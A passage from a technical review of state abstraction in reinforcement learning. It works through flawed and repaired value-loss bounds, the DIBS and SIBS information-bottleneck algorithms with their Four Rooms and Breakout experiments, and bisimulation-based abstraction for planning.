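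V^πE(s) − V^πφ(s) = Σ_a (πE(a|s) − πφ(a|s)) Q^πE(s, a) + γ Σ_a πφ(a|s) Σ_s′ T(s′|s, a) (V^πE(s′) − V^πφ(s′)).

The second term adds later losses to the loss at s, weighted by the full probability of πφ. The paper's version weights them only by the difference between the two policies, so it leaves out most of the later loss.

For example, suppose the expert always stays in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. The agent also starts there, but at each step it has a 0.01 probability of moving to a state with no reward and no way out. With γ = 0.99, the expert's value is 100. The agent's value V satisfies V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V, which gives 50.3, so the agent loses 49.7. But the divergence in the rewarding state is −ln 0.99, or 0.01005, so by the lemma the loss would be at most 14.2.

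Multiplying the lemma's limit by a constant would not fix this, because the actual loss can exceed the limit by a larger and larger factor as γ approaches 1. With γ = 0.999 and a fall once in a thousand steps, the agent loses 500 out of 1,000, but the lemma's limit is 45.

Merging states can produce such cases. Suppose each step brings state x with probability 0.99 and state y with probability 0.01, and both give a reward of 1. The agent must take action a in x and b in y, and it receives no reward after any mistake. The expert makes no mistakes and has a value of 100. If x and y share a label, the abstract policy averages the expert's actions, so it takes a with probability 0.99. Its average divergence from the expert is 0.056, so the lemma limits the loss to 33, but the actual loss is 66. Even the best policy for a single label, which always takes a, loses 50. The theorem therefore fails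 here for every positive β, and adding 1 for the label doesn't make it hold once β is large enough to matter.

The supplement by Abel and colleagues also has a corollary with a related mistake. They use their bound on how far the state distribution can move when the policy changes to conclude that the values of two policies differ by at most Δ·γ·VMAX, where Δ is the largest total difference in action probabilities in any state. Their derivation multiplies the discounted rewards by 1 − γ, a factor that belongs in the definition of the state distribution but not in the definition of value. Removing this factor makes the bound 1/(1 − γ) times larger. In the example of the fall, Δ is 0.02, so the corollary's bound is about 2 and the corrected bound is 198.

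### Repairing the value bound

An identity known as the performance-difference lemma accounts for later losses correctly. It is the general form of the identity given earlier for an optimal policy, and researchers usually credit it to Kakade and Langford (2002). Let dE be the distribution of states that the expert visits from s0, with the visit at step t weighted by (1 − γ)γᵗ. Then

V^πE(s0) − V^πφ(s0) = 1/(1 − γ) × E_dE[ Σ_a πE(a|s) (Q^πφ(s, a) − V^πφ(s)) ].

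The short proof in *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) uses the same cancellation between neighbouring steps as before, but it follows the expert and replaces V* with V^πφ. This leaves the expert's total reward minus V^πφ(s0).

Getting from here to a divergence takes three more steps. V^πφ(s) is the average of Q^πφ(s, a) under πφ, so the sum in the identity equals

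Σ_a (πE(a|s) − πφ(a|s)) Q^πφ(s, a),

a form that *Slowly Changing Adversarial Bandit Algorithms are Efficient for Discounted MDPs* (2022) uses to split an agent's regret into a separate contribution from each state.

If rewards lie between 0 and RMAX, then Q^πφ lies between 0 and VMAX. The differences in probability add up to zero, so subtracting VMAX/2 from every Q^πφ leaves the sum unchanged. Each shifted value has absolute value at most VMAX/2, so the sum is at most VMAX times the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences.

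Finally, Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to √(KL/2), and the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average. The result is

V^πE(s0) − V^πφ(s0) ≤ VMAX √(k/2)/(1 − γ),

where k is the average divergence over dE. If the start state is drawn from a distribution that stays the same under the expert's policy, then dE is that distribution, and the bound holds for the average value loss that appears in J. With Abel and colleagues' discounted source, it holds for the loss from s0 but not, in general, for the loss averaged over the source.

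Fan and Ramadge had already published the same bound for imitation learning, with a different proof, in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They apply one step of the agent's policy to the expert's state distribution, which changes that distribution by at most γ times the average total variation distance between the policies. Each further step multiplies the distance to the agent's own distribution by at most γ. The two state distributions therefore differ by at most γ/(1 − γ) times that average. This improves on the bound in Abel and colleagues' supplement, which uses the distance between the policies at the worst state instead of an average.

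Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, prove a version of the bound that is four times larger. One factor of 2 comes from allowing negative rewards and the other from using a weaker form of Pinsker's inequality.

The repaired bound is below VMAX only if k is less than 2(1 − γ)², which is 0.0002 when γ = 0.99. If the expert is deterministic, the bound is then informative only when the agent disagrees with the expert on fewer than about one step in 5,000.

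### A tighter version

An argument not taken from these papers gives a much tighter bound. Suppose the run ends with probability 1 − γ after each step. The probability that it ends at step t is then (1 − γ)γᵗ, so a policy's value is its expected reward at the last step, divided by 1 − γ. The values of two policies therefore differ by at most VMAX times the total variation distance between their distributions over whole runs.

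The divergence between those distributions is easy to compute. The transitions and the chance of stopping are the same for both policies, so only the choice of actions contributes. Step t takes place with probability γᵗ, and the total is the sum of γᵗ times the expected divergence at step t, which is k/(1 − γ). Applying Pinsker's inequality once to the whole run, instead of separately in each state, gives

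V^πE(s0) − V^πφ(s0) ≤ VMAX √(k/(2(1 − γ))).

This is informative for k below 2(1 − γ), or 0.02 with γ = 0.99, which is a hundred times the earlier limit. It also shows that, if the source is stationary under the expert, Lemma 2 is correct for γ up to 3/4, because √(2k) is then at least as large as the new factor. With such a source, the lemma also holds for any γ if actions don't affect transitions, as in the four-state example, because a wrong action then has no later consequences. But Abel and colleagues state the lemma for any distribution of states, and then it can fail at every positive γ. If the distribution covers only states where the two policies agree, k is zero, but the policies can still differ in value because they may act differently in states they reach later.

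Another bound holds when the expert is deterministic. If the agent takes the expert's action in a state with probability q, the total variation distance there is 1 − q and the divergence is −ln q, which is at least as large. The average distance is therefore at most k, so by the performance-difference lemma the loss is at most VMAX·k/(1 − γ).

The table compares the bounds for the agent that sometimes falls, with γ = 0.99 and a largest possible loss of 100.

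| | Falls once in 100 steps | Falls once in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Actual loss | 49.7 | 0.98 |
| Lemma 2 | 14.2 | 1.41 |
| Bound of Fan and Ramadge | 709 | 70.7 |
| Bound from whole runs | 70.9 | 7.07 |
| Bound for a deterministic expert | 100.5 | 1.00 |

The bound in Lemma 2 is too low in the first column but happens to hold in the second. No valid bound is best in both columns.

Xu and colleagues argue that the factor 1/(1 − γ)² in their bound is unavoidable, but their example supports a weaker conclusion. An agent chooses once between two states that it can never leave. One gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives −1. The expert chooses the better state with probability 0.9 and the imitator with probability 0.85. The loss is 0.1γ/(1 − γ) and k is about 0.011(1 − γ), so the loss grows like k/(1 − γ)², as they point out. But their theorem contains √k, and √k/(1 − γ)² grows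 faster than the loss as γ approaches 1. The bound from whole runs grows at the same rate as the loss. Since rewards here span a range of 2, that bound is 0.148/(1 − γ), about one and a half times the actual loss when γ is near 1.

Both papers also consider generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains an agent to visit states and take actions with nearly the same distribution as the expert. Fan and Ramadge show that if the Jensen-Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of the KL divergence) between the two distributions is at most ε, the agent loses at most √(2ε)·VMAX, with no further factor of 1/(1 − γ). For the agent that falls once in a hundred steps, this bound is 66. It is better because the divergence already accounts for the time the agent spends in the state with no reward. But this also makes the divergence depend on where the agent goes, and so on all the labels at once,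 which means it can't serve as a fixed distortion for state abstraction.

With both repairs, a stationary source and δ at most 1/4, the theorem becomes

|Sφ|_δ + β E[V^πE(s) − V^πφ(s)] ≤ 1 + H(Sφ)/(δ log(1/δ)) + β VMAX √(k/(2(1 − γ))).

The right-hand side is still at most an increasing function of Ĵ, by the same step as before. The theorem therefore keeps its general form, but the bound is much looser when γ is close to 1.

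### Why an upper bound is not an approximation

Even a correct version of the theorem wouldn't support Abel and colleagues' claim to have proved that J is "well-approximated" by the bottleneck objective, because it would only bound J from above. If J(φ) ≤ f(Ĵ(φ)) for every abstraction φ, then the abstraction with the smallest Ĵ has a J of at most f(min Ĵ), but another abstraction could have a far smaller J. Ruling that out would also require a lower bound on J that rises with Ĵ.

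No useful lower bound of that kind exists. Suppose that every action gives a reward of 1 in each of 1,000 equally common states, and that actions don't affect transitions. All policies are equally good, so a single label gives the lowest possible J, which is 1 for any β. But if the expert chooses between two actions with slightly different probabilities in each state, merging any states leaves some divergence from the expert's policy. With a large enough β, the replacement objective is then smallest when every state has its own label, which makes J equal to 1,000.

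Minimising Ĵ can also leave too few labels. In the four-state example with β = 1 and the expert who acts at random 5% of the time, minimising Ĵ leaves one label, although J, with the best policy for each set of labels, is 3.25 for one label and 1.75 for two. If we multiply every reward by 100, minimising Ĵ still leaves one label, but J is now 226 for one and −23 for two. The second value is negative because an agent with two labels can avoid the expert's random mistakes, which now lose much more reward. A larger β in Ĵ would give two labels here, but an apprentice who doesn't know the rewards can't tell how large β should be.

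The theorem can still certify a particular abstraction once it has been found, by whatever method. If the abstraction's entropy and divergence are small enough to make the repaired bound small, then few labels are in common use and the agent loses little value. This check requires an upper limit on the rewards, which an apprentice would have to get from somewhere other than the expert's behaviour.

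## The algorithm for matching an expert, and its experiments

Abel and colleagues minimise Ĵ with two algorithms. DIBS (Deterministic Information Bottleneck for State abstraction) gives each state a single label. SIBS, the stochastic version, lets a state's label vary at random. Both require the expert's action probabilities πE(a|s) in every state and the distribution ρE(s) of states the expert visits.

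### One round of DIBS

DIBS starts with as many labels as states and gives each state a label at random. It then repeats three steps:

1. For each state s, give every label z the score log ρφ(z) − β KL(πE(·|s) ‖ πφ(·|z)), and assign s to the label with the highest score.
2. Recompute each label's probability ρφ(z) by adding up ρE(s) over the states that now have label z.
3. Recompute each label's policy πφ(·|z) by averaging the expert's action probabilities over those states, with ρE(s) as the weights.

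A run ends when a round changes the labels, their probabilities and their policies by no more than a tolerance, set to 0.001 in the experiments. The published pseudocode gives all labels the same probability at the start, so their initial policies must differ. Otherwise every label would get the same score in the first round.

SIBS changes the first step. It gives state s the label z with probability proportional to ρφ(z) 2^(−β KL), using the same divergence, instead of choosing the best label. In the other two steps, each state counts towards a label in proportion to its probability of receiving that label.

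The score depends on a state only through the expert's action probabilities there. DIBS therefore gives two states with the same probabilities the same label, as long as it breaks ties by a fixed rule, so after one round it never uses more labels than the expert has distinct sets of action probabilities.

Suppose that in the four-state example the expert takes the best action with probability 0.95. (The expert in the last section took it with probability 0.975, because it picked an action at random 5% of the time.) If all four states share a label, the policy for that label takes a with probability 0.725. The entropy of the labels is zero and the average divergence is 0.562 bits, so Ĵ = 0.562β. If s4 has its own label, the labels reproduce the expert's policy exactly and Ĵ is their entropy, 0.811 bits. The second label therefore lowers Ĵ only when β exceeds 0.811/0.562, or 1.44.

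Suppose DIBS starts with a separate label for each state. The labels of s1, s2 and s3 have the same probability and the same policy, so they tie, and all three states go to the first of them. State s4 keeps its own label. In the next round, DIBS scores s4's own label at log(1/4) = −2 and the shared label at log(3/4) − 3.82β, or −0.415 − 3.82β, because the expert's policies in the two groups diverge by 3.82 bits. State s4 therefore keeps its own label if β is above 0.415. So for any β between 0.415 and 1.44, DIBS stops at two labels, although one label would give a lower Ĵ.

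### Four Rooms

Abel and colleagues tested both algorithms in the 11-by-11 Four Rooms grid. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and earns 1 for reaching the top right corner, with γ = 0.99. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and to each side with probability 0.05. The expert follows an optimal policy but picks its action at random 5% of the time. They made 500 runs with β between 0 and 4, in steps that Abel gives as 0.2.

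At β = 0, DIBS usually ended with one label, and the resulting policy was worth about 0.45 less than the expert's. This is a large loss, because the goal is at least 20 moves away and no policy can be worth more than 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.83, from the start. With two labels, an agent could already do nearly as well as the expert. DIBS's policies improved rapidly as β rose and almost matched the expert's at β = 1. SIBS's policies hardly improved until β = 1, but beyond that they also came to match the expert's almost exactly.

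The paper also shows three of the groupings that DIBS found, with four, five and nine labels. The text and subcaptions give β as 1, 2 and 20, but the main caption gives 2, 20 and 200. The main caption is probably wrong, because Abel later reprinted the pictures with 1, 2 and 20. At β = 1, the four labels correspond roughly to the four directions of movement. The additional labels at higher β brought no further gain in value, and Abel and colleagues attribute them to the weaker pressure to compress.

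That explanation is incomplete. An expert with one best action per state and 5% uniform noise has at most four distinct sets of action probabilities, one for each direction, so DIBS should not end with five or nine labels. Either the expert's behaviour was more varied than the description implies, for instance because it chose among equally good actions, or the program differed from the pseudocode.

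### Why β = 1 is a threshold

The objective itself is a better explanation for why SIBS lagged behind than the one Abel and colleagues suspected, which was that random abstractions are harder to search through than deterministic ones.

Let A be the expert's action. Up to a constant that is the same for every abstraction, DIBS minimises H(Sφ) − βI(Sφ; A) and SIBS minimises I(S; Sφ) − βI(Sφ; A). A label can't carry more information about the action than about the state, or more about the state than its own entropy:

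I(Sφ; A) ≤ I(S; Sφ) ≤ H(Sφ).

Therefore, if β is at most 1, neither objective can fall below zero. Giving all states the same label makes both objectives zero, so it is a global minimum for each. In *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019) give this argument for the bottleneck in general.

So SIBS was right not to improve. Its search is also easy in this range, as another way of writing the objective makes clear:

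I(S; Sφ) − βI(Sφ; A) = (1 − β) I(S; Sφ) + β I(S; Sφ|A).

Both terms on the right are convex functions of the encoder p(z|s), and their weights are nonnegative for β up to 1, so every local minimum of the objective is then global. Because the expert is noisy, all the divergences are finite, and SIBS can't get stuck at an encoder that gives a label zero probability in some states. It converges to labels that carry no information about the state.

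The corresponding formula for DIBS is

H(Sφ) − βI(Sφ; A) = (1 − β) H(Sφ) + β H(Sφ|A),

and here both terms are concave. A concave function has its minima at the corners of the region it is defined on, and the corners are the deterministic groupings. Many of them can be local minima. The early gains of DIBS in Four Rooms came from stopping at such points. Even at β = 1, where DIBS almost matched the expert, a single label would have given a lower Ĵ than the four it found. If DIBS had minimised its objective perfectly, its policies would have been no better than those of SIBS.

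### How the starting labels decide the outcome

The four-state example is small enough to check every possible start, since there are only 4⁴ = 256 ways to give four labels to four states. If the initial probabilities and policies come from these random labels and ties go to the lowest-numbered label, every run ends with either a single label or the two labels that reproduce the expert's policy. The expert's policy is worth 14.5 on average and the single label's policy is worth 11.125, so a run that ends with one label loses 3.375.

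| β | Starts that end with two labels | Average loss relative to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.41 | 0 of 256 | 3.38 |
| 0.42 to 1.40 | 144 of 256 | 1.48 |
| 1.41 to 4.17 | 216 of 256 | 0.53 |
| Above 4.18 | 252 of 256 | 0.05 |

The average loss falls in steps as β rises, with the largest drop well below β = 1. With many more states there would be many more steps, and the average would look like the smooth improvement in Four Rooms. The table shows no change at β = 1.44, where the best grouping changes from one label to two, because DIBS compares labels one state at a time rather than comparing whole groupings.

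DIBS can also stop with too few labels. At β = 2, the two labels have a lower Ĵ than a single label, 0.811 against 1.124 bits. But if s1, s2 and s4 start with one label and s3 with another, s3 moves to the common label in the first round and all four states stay there. Since an empty label never comes back into use, a single label is a fixed point for every β. A user who wants a low Ĵ should therefore run DIBS from many starts and keep the best result. The Four Rooms plots average over runs, so they show how a typical run performs, not the best one.

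### How far above 1 the threshold lies

Above β = 1, a single label may still be the best solution. Wu and colleagues give a condition under which it isn't, for a random encoder. Take any set Ω of states with total probability p(Ω), and let p(a|Ω) be the expert's average action probabilities there. Informative labels do better than a single one if

β > [1/p(Ω) − 1] / [Σ_a p(a|Ω)²/p(a) − 1].

In the four-state example with Ω = {s4}, the right-hand side is (4 − 1)/(0.95²/0.275 + 0.05²/0.725 − 1), or 1.31. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the exact threshold for SIBS is slightly lower, at about 1.26. Near the threshold, the label that gives the most information about the action per bit about the state is a rarely used one that comes from s4 three times in four. Each use of it gives 0.629 bits about the action and 0.792 bits about the state. DIBS can't use such a label because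 it must give s4 the same label on every visit, so its threshold is 1.44.

In Four Rooms both thresholds are probably closer to 1. If the best action were up in half of the states the expert visits and right in the other half, a second label would improve the objective once β passed 1.14 for DIBS, and at most 1.08 for SIBS. With steps of 0.2, the first β above both thresholds would be 1.2, which fits the sudden improvement of SIBS after β = 1.

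The threshold rises as the expert becomes more erratic. Wu and colleagues trained a neural version of the bottleneck to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones after flipping 20% of the training labels. Its accuracy was no better than guessing for β below 3.25 and rose sharply above that. With more noise, the transition could come at a β of around 500. If the expert in the four-state example took the best action only 60% of the time, DIBS would gain from a second label only above β = 37, even though the labels would be just as useful to an agent that takes the expert's most frequent action in each state. A value of β that works well with one expert can therefore fail completely with another who has the same best actions but takes them less consistently.

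### Breakout

DIBS stores a label for every state, which is impossible when the states are images. For the Atari game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, Abel and colleagues replaced this table of labels with a variational autoencoder. In a variational autoencoder, one neural network, the encoder, turns an input into a probability distribution over short codes, and a second, the decoder, normally reconstructs the input from a code. Here the decoder produced action probabilities instead, so it served as the abstract policy.

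The difficulty is the rate. Computing I(S; Sφ) requires the overall distribution q(z) of the codes, averaged over all the screens the expert might see. The autoencoder uses a fixed distribution p(z) in its place. Writing q(z|s) for the encoder, the quantity it minimises is

E[KL(q(z|s) ‖ p(z))] = I(S; Sφ) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)).

This follows from multiplying and dividing by q(z) inside the logarithm of the divergence, then splitting the logarithm into two terms. The last divergence is never negative, so the left-hand side is an upper bound on the rate. The threshold from the last section also applies here, so if β is at most 1, the network can't do better than to ignore the screen and draw every code from p(z).

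Only SIBS extends to codes that are lists of continuous numbers. Strouse and Schwab note that the entropy of a continuous code has no lower bound, so for every β, an objective that minimises it has a meaningless solution that gives all inputs exactly the same code.

The expert was a network that Abel and colleagues had trained on Breakout with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The encoder produced a distribution over codes of 25 numbers. The expert played throughout the 2,000 training episodes, and the score for each β is an average over 100 further episodes. The agent generally did better with a larger β, as in Four Rooms, but it never reached the expert's level. Abel and colleagues suspected that 25 numbers were too few. Training only on states from the expert's play may also have contributed, because an agent that plays slightly worse soon gets into positions that an expert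 rarely would.

To find out what the codes contained, they trained another network to reconstruct the screens from them. At β = 2 the reconstructions were poor, while at β = 2048 they showed the paddle's position and the shape of the remaining bricks. Abel later cautioned that such pictures may reflect what is easy to reconstruct as well as what the code represents.

The Breakout experiment showed that the method can run on images, but it doesn't yield an abstraction in the sense of a small set of states. Two screens almost never get the same code, so the method reduces the number of bits without producing a countable set of labels or a smaller table of values.

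### Several tasks, and an agent in control

A grouping of states made for one goal may be useless for another. In their supplement, Abel and colleagues ran DIBS with the same β on four tasks in Four Rooms, each with the goal in a different corner. They then merged two states only if all four groupings had merged them. The resulting grouping can represent the policy that DIBS found for each task.

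At β = 0, all states shared one label. At a larger β, the combined grouping kept large connected regions inside the rooms together and grouped opposite doorways with each other. As β increased further, only small regions remained, and many cells had their own labels.

Intersecting the groupings is simple but can undo most of the compression. Four tasks with four labels each allow up to 4⁴ = 256 combinations, more than the 121 cells of the grid. DIBS also chooses each grouping independently, so it may put boundaries in slightly different places when a common boundary would work almost as well for all the tasks. An alternative is to treat the expert's actions in all four tasks as a single variable to predict, and run DIBS once. The ideal grouping for this case was unknown, as was how close the intersected grouping came to it.

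In the agent-controlled variant described earlier, the agent's state distribution came close to the expert's for β above 1. Abel later reported values similar to the expert's for β above 2.

This works for a large β because labels then rarely mix states in which the expert behaves differently. If a label covers only states in which the expert behaves identically, the label's policy is the expert's policy, however often the agent visits each of those states. The source distribution affects the policy only when a label is mixed. Once no labels are mixed, the agent acts exactly like the expert, and in the next round it visits the same states. Abel left open the harder question of whether the rounds also converge when some labels remain mixed.

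### Other ways to measure the mismatch

One can avoid infinite divergences by adding noise to the expert or by comparing the policies with a different measure. Wasserstein DIBS, a variant from 2022, uses the Wasserstein distance, which is finite even if the two policies have no action in common. The bisimulation metric uses the same distance to compare transitions, but there probability moves between states instead of actions. Wasserstein DIBS reportedly achieved a better trade-off between compression and performance than DIBS, with good decisions even at low rates.

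If the distance between any two different actions is 1, the Wasserstein distance equals the total variation distance, which by Pinsker's inequality is at most √(KL/2). It therefore gives tighter bounds than the KL divergence. It can also account for similarities between actions, such as steering 10 or 12 degrees to the left, whereas the KL divergence treats all actions as equally different.

A drawback of the change is that the distance isn't in bits, so β has a different meaning. With a single label in the four-state example, the average distance from the expert's policy is 0.34, and a second label is worth adding only when β is above 2.4, instead of 1.44. A fair comparison of the two algorithms therefore has to use the same rate rather than the same β.

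The other drawback is that the averaging step can raise the Wasserstein distance. In DIBS this step never raises the distortion, because the average of the expert's policies has the smallest average divergence from them. In the example, a single label that takes action a with probability 0.95 is at an average Wasserstein distance of 0.225 from the expert, compared with 0.34 for the average policy. An algorithm that keeps the averaging step may therefore increase its own objective from one round to the next.

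For continuous states, Abel describes a method from work led by Kavosh Asadi that drops the rate altogether. It fixes the number of labels in advance and trains a neural network to choose the label probabilities φ(z|s) that make the expert's recorded actions as likely as possible, which means maximising the sum, over all recorded states and actions, of

log Σ_z φ(z|s) πφ(a|z).

To simplify training, the method takes the abstract policy πφ as given. Its divergence has the sum over labels inside the logarithm, so it measures how well the agent's overall behaviour in a state matches the expert's. SIBS instead measures the divergence for each label separately and then averages, which penalises an encoder for mixing two labels even if the mixture reproduces the expert's policy exactly.

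All of these methods need an expert, or at least a record of good behaviour, so the problem must already be solved. Abel and colleagues named learning without an expert as the first extension they hoped to make. They also did not settle which kinds of compression make an agent learn faster. The groupings with four, five and nine labels all allow near-optimal behaviour, but some may be easier to learn with than others.

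## Bisimulation distance as the distortion, with refinement during planning

Rosas replaces the expert with a model of the environment. He uses a bisimulation distance as the distortion and makes the abstraction finer as planning proceeds. He compresses actions along with states, because comparing only actions with the same name misses many regularities.

### Matching different actions

*Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms* (Taylor, Precup and Panangaden, 2008) gives the example of a cross-shaped grid with a central cell and four arms of six cells each. The agent earns a reward of 1 in the centre. Moving south in the north arm is equivalent to moving north at the same distance from the centre in the south arm. Bisimulation matches each action only with itself, so it merges none of the 25 cells. If "toward the centre" counted as one action in all four arms, seven classes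 would be enough, one for the centre and one for each distance from it.

An MDP homomorphism consists of a map f from states to abstract states and, for each state s, a map g_s from actions to abstract actions. Taking a in s must give the same reward as taking g_s(a) in f(s), and it must lead into each abstract state with the same probability. An optimal policy for the smaller MDP then gives an optimal policy for the original. In state s, the agent looks up the abstract action for f(s) and takes any action that g_s maps to it. If g_s leaves every action unchanged in every state, the homomorphism is a bisimulation.

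Taylor and colleagues describe the same merging as a relation between states, which they call lax bisimulation. Two states are related if every action in one has a counterpart in the other with the same reward and the same probability of moving into each class. They prove that two states are related exactly when some homomorphism merges them.

In the four-state example, a homomorphism merges s1, s2 and s4. Each has one action that earns 1 and one that earns nothing, and each moves to s3 with probability 1/4 and otherwise stays in the group. The label takes 0.811 bits, and the agent loses no value if it translates "the better action" to a in s1 and s2 and to b in s4.

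The agent can't interpret the abstract action correctly from the label alone, though. It has to distinguish s4 from the other states, which takes 0.811 bits per step, as much as best-action equivalence. A homomorphism shrinks the planning problem but doesn't necessarily reduce what the agent must perceive to act.

*Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions* (Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues, 2020) extends abstract actions over several steps. Each abstract action is a policy on the original states that starts anywhere in one abstract state and runs until the agent leaves it. If every room of a grid is an abstract state, one such action might take the agent to the door on the right. Suppose every abstract state has an action whose value is within ε of following the optimal policy until the agent leaves, whichever original state the agent starts from. Then the best policy built from these actions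 loses at most ε/(1 − γ). The loss can be at most ε only if every original state has an abstract action within ε of the best. The size of the rooms doesn't appear in the bound, because the policy inside each room still depends on the agent's exact cell.

### A distance between state-action pairs

A small change in one reward is enough to break an exact homomorphism, just as it breaks a bisimulation. Taylor and colleagues therefore define a distance between pairs of a state and an action:

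d((s, a), (t, b)) = |R(s, a) − R(t, b)| + γ W_D(T(·|s, a), T(·|t, b)).

As in the bisimulation metric, W_D is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions over next states. (Taylor and colleagues use adjustable weights in place of 1 and γ.) It needs a distance D between states, which comes from matching each action with the closest one in the other state:

D(s, t) = max { max_a min_b d((s, a), (t, b)), max_b min_a d((s, a), (t, b)) }.

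This is a Hausdorff distance, the usual way of comparing two sets of points. It is the distance from the hardest-to-match action in either set to its closest match in the other. The two equations depend on each other, and repeated substitution solves them.

Taylor and colleagues prove that D is at least the difference in optimal value and at most the bisimulation metric. In the four-state example, D equals the difference in optimal value for every pair of states.

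| Pair | Difference in V* | Lax distance D | Bisimulation metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 and s2 | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |
| s1 (or s2) and s4 | 0 | 0 | 1.29 |
| s1 (or s2) and s3 | 2 | 2 | 2.29 |
| s3 and s4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Because s3 has an extra reward, the lax distance still separates it from s1 and s2, although merging the three states would be harmless.

To test the lax distance, Taylor and colleagues randomly merged cells of the cross that were within a tolerance of each other, with moves that succeed 80% of the time. As the tolerance grew, the number of classes under the lax distance quickly fell to six or seven, close to the natural grouping. The ordinary metric needed much larger tolerances and first merged neighbouring cells, which can behave quite differently. Because the lax distance has a weaker guarantee, with a bound twice as large at the same tolerance, Taylor and colleagues gave it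 half the tolerance in the comparison.

### Soft labels and two rates

In Rosas's version, both kinds of label can be random. State s receives label z with probability p(z|s), and action a in state s receives label u with probability p(u|s, a). A decoder g then maps each pair of labels back to a representative pair g(z, u) of an original state and action. The objective is to minimise

I(S; Z) + λ I(S, A; U|Z) + β E[d((S, A), g(Z, U))].

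The first term is the information the state label carries about the state. The second is the information the action label adds once the state label is known, and λ sets its weight relative to the first. When λ = 1, the two terms add up to I(S, A; Z, U), the information the two labels together carry about the state and action.

The decoder could also be random, but randomness wouldn't reduce the average distance. With the encoder fixed, a random decoder's average distance is a weighted average of the distances from its possible choices, and the best single choice does at least as well.

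If all eight state-action pairs in the example are equally common, identifying one takes 3 bits. The homomorphism uses 0.811 bits for the state and 1 bit for the action, and every pair is at distance zero from its representative.

Several older kinds of abstraction are special cases or limits of this objective, given enough labels and a suitable distance.

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Deterministic labels, zero distortion | MDP homomorphism |
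| Deterministic state labels, original actions, zero distortion | Bisimulation |
| Original actions, some distortion allowed | Ordinary approximate state abstraction |
| λ = 0 | Free matching of actions, similar to lax bisimulation |
| Fixed number of labels, β growing without limit | Clustering around representatives, known as K-medoids |

The fourth case is similar but not identical to lax bisimulation, because the objective averages the distances between pairs, while D depends on the action that is hardest to match. Keeping the original actions also differs from giving all actions one label, which would leave the agent with no choices.

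To minimise the objective, Rosas alternates between updating the encoder with Blahut-Arimoto and choosing a new representative for each label. The new representative is the pair with the smallest average distance to the pairs assigned to that label. Like the information bottleneck, the method can converge to a local minimum.

### Errors from planning and errors from merging

Suppose a planner has found a value V̄(z) for each state label z. Its estimate for an original state s is W(s) = Σ_z p(z|s) V̄(z). To improve the estimate, the planner applies one step of value iteration (a Bellman update, B), but only at each label's representative state r(z). The updated value there, (BW)(r(z)), becomes the label's new value.

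Rosas separates two sources of error. The learning error L is the largest change that one such update would make to any label's value. The abstraction error Δ comes from replacing a state s by the representative of a label drawn for it. It is the average distance D between the two, for whichever state has the largest average. His main theorem is

max_s |W(s) − V*(s)| ≤ (L + Δ)/(1 − γ).

The proof uses three comparisons. Let E be the left-hand side and W′ the estimate after one update, so W′(s) = Σ_z p(z|s) (BW)(r(z)).

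1. W and W′ differ by at most L, because averaging over labels can't increase the largest difference between their values.
2. W′(s) is an average of BW over representatives. A Bellman update multiplies the largest difference between two value functions by at most γ, and it leaves V* unchanged. So W′(s) is within γE of the same average of V*.
3. The average of V* over representatives is within Δ of V*(s), because optimal values differ by no more than D.

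Together these give E ≤ L + γE + Δ, which rearranges to the theorem.

Rosas's own proof needs an additional assumption. He compares BW at a state with BW at its representative, so his distance between two states must bound the difference in BW between them. A planner's estimates can violate this condition, because W may differ between two almost identical states by far more than their distance if the states have different labels. The proof above uses the distance only to bound differences in V*, which Taylor and colleagues' inequality allows, so the theorem holds for any estimate W.

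### When to refine

More planning with the same labels reduces L but does not change Δ. Once L has fallen to Δ, the bound is 2Δ/(1 − γ), and further planning with those labels could at most halve it. Rosas concludes that the planner should then move to a finer abstraction. Earlier adaptive methods refined the abstraction when transition estimates became distinguishable or when a verification test failed.

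The procedure has six steps:

1. Compute or estimate the distance between state-action pairs.
2. Choose λ, a maximum number of labels and a small initial β.
3. Minimise the objective at this β and record the remaining distortion.
4. Plan with the labels until the learning error falls to that distortion.
5. Raise β, and search for new labels starting from the old encoder and representatives.
6. Stop when the estimate is accurate enough or the budget runs out.

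In his experiments, the planner also carries its value estimates over to the new labels. It skips any abstraction for which the learning error is already below the distortion.

The saving comes from doing the early, inaccurate rounds of planning on fewer labels. If each round multiplies the learning error by γ = 0.95, the error takes 45 rounds to fall tenfold, and very fine labels would be wasted on most of those rounds.

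### From a value estimate to a policy

The theorem bounds the error of a value estimate, not the loss from acting on it. In the four-state example, s1, s2 and s4 are each worth 14.5, so the estimate can be exact if they share a label. An agent that takes the same original action in all three still loses 2.5. To act well, it has to compare the actions available in the original state.

This is what the agent does in Rosas's experiments, which estimate action values. Each state-action pair receives a label z with probability p(z|s, a), and the estimate is

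Q̂(s, a) = Σ_z p(z|s, a) Q̄(z),

where Q̄(z) is the planner's value for the label. In each original state, the agent takes the original action with the highest Q̂.

The proof above carries over to pairs, with L now the largest change in any Q̄(z). For Δ, take the average distance d between a pair and the representative of its label, at the pair where this is largest. Then Q̂ is within (L + Δ)/(1 − γ) of Q*. By the same argument as for planning with an ε-abstraction, the policy then loses at most

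2(L + Δ)/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, this bound too says nothing once L + Δ reaches 0.025.

Taylor and colleagues state a stronger result, with only one factor of 1/(1 − γ). They claim that any policy on the labels has nearly the same value in the abstract MDP as in the original if merged states are close together. An MDP with four states is a counterexample. Suppose s leads to x and t leads to y, both without reward. In x and y, action a earns 1, action b earns nothing, and the agent stays where it is after either action. The distance between x and y is zero, and so is the distance between s and t. Suppose also that s and t share a label, x and y have separate labels, and the policy takes a in x and b in y. Starting from s, the agent earns 1 at every step after the first. The abstract MDP averages s and t, so the policy's value there is half as large, although the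 theorem allows no difference. The proof relies on an inequality that holds for optimal values but not for the values of every policy.

### Averages and worst cases

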